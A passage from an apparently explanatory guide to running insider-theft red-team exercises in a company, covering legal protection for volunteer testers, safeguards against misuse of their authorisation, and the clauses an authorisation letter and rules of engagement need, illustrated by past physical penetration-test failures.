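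Whistleblowers also copy documents to support their claims, and their activity can look like Ding's in the logs. Analysts who get better at catching this copying through an exercise will also catch some whistleblowers. The analysts need a rule for this in advance, such as referring any case that involves safety documents to the same outside lawyer before questioning the employee.

### Protecting the mock thief

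An outside tester who gets into trouble can show a contract and has an employer to defend them, but an engineer who volunteers to copy markers for a year has neither protection unless the company provides it. The engineer's manager and most people in human resources and the legal department don't know about the exercise, so they would treat an alert as a real theft. Most Californian employees also work at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason.

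The company should therefore sign an agreement with the volunteer before the first marker moves. It can promise

- not to dismiss, discipline or sue them for the acts the agreement lists
- to pay for their lawyer, their bail and their salary during any investigation
- to confirm to the police and prosecutors, in writing and at any hour, that it asked for those acts
- to correct any record or rumour that describes them as a thief

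The company can't promise volunteers that they won't be prosecuted, because prosecutors decide that. In Iowa, testers were charged despite having written authorisation. Volunteers need to know this before agreeing. An arrest can cause lasting trouble even without a conviction, particularly for an engineer who works on a visa or hopes for a security clearance. A company that wants volunteers to decide freely should pay for each of them to spend an hour with their own lawyer.

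The people who made the promises may also leave within a year. If the head of security resigns and nobody else knows where the only copy of the agreement is, the volunteer may be unable to prove that the test was authorized. An outside law firm should hold a copy, and a senior executive outside the security team should sign the agreement.

The agreement also creates a risk for the company, because a dishonest volunteer could use it as an excuse for stealing. The protection should therefore cover only the numbered markers and the named outside account. The volunteer records every forbidden act the same day, and someone on the control team compares the record with the logs each week. If 200 markers exist and 203 files have left, the control team should treat the other three as a real theft until someone explains them. The company should not penalize a volunteer for an honest mistake, such as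 copying a neighbouring file, if they report it promptly.

### What the letter and the rules must contain

The testers need two documents. The authorisation letter is a page or two that they carry and can show to a guard or a police officer. The rules of engagement are longer, and only the control team, the testers and the lawyers see them. Most of the clauses correspond to something that went wrong at Seal Beach or in Iowa:

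| Clause | Where it belongs | The failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures from whoever controls each building and system | Letter | The sheriff didn't accept that the state's courts could authorise entry to a county building |
| The name of a senior officer in each local police force who knows about the test | Letter | Officials had told the testers they could go before the sheriff overruled them |
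| Permitted methods in plain words, such as "may pick the lock of the side door at night" | Both | The rules allowed lockpicking, but the client said that it hadn't expected forced entry |
| Exact places and hours, with everything else forbidden | Both | Sheridan expected the exercise to stay on and around the base, and the team took him from his home |
| No weapons, restraint or physical force | Rules | One side understood "no undue force", the other "no broken bones" |
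| Written consent from anyone who will play a victim | Rules | Sheridan knew about the exercise but not about his part in it |
| A stop word that anyone can use, including the person under test | Rules | The men refused Sheridan's requests to leave |
| An observer who doesn't report to the red team's leader | Rules | Nobody in the motel room stopped the beating |
| Changes only in writing, with the control team's approval | Rules | A telephone call extended the captivity overnight |
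| Medical help on request, which ends the exercise | Rules | The men refused to let Sheridan see a doctor |
| A plan for bystanders, who may always call the police | Rules | Sheridan's wife nearly shot a tester, and the base told her not to call |
| Legal costs, bail and salary for arrested testers | Rules | The Iowa dispute lasted more than six years |

Telling the police in advance could give the test away, because an officer may know one of the guards. It is usually unnecessary for an exercise conducted entirely on computers. In a break-in at night, armed officers may respond to an alarm, so the testers' safety should come before secrecy.

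The letter also needs telephone numbers that somebody will answer. If each contact has a 70% chance of picking up at one in the morning, and those chances are independent, two contacts give a 91% chance of reaching somebody and three give 97%. A few days before the test, the control team should call the numbers at that hour and ask each contact to explain in their own words what the testers may do. A contact who says only that the testers will send some emails and look at the locks hasn't understood the contract, and could mislead a deputy who calls to check.
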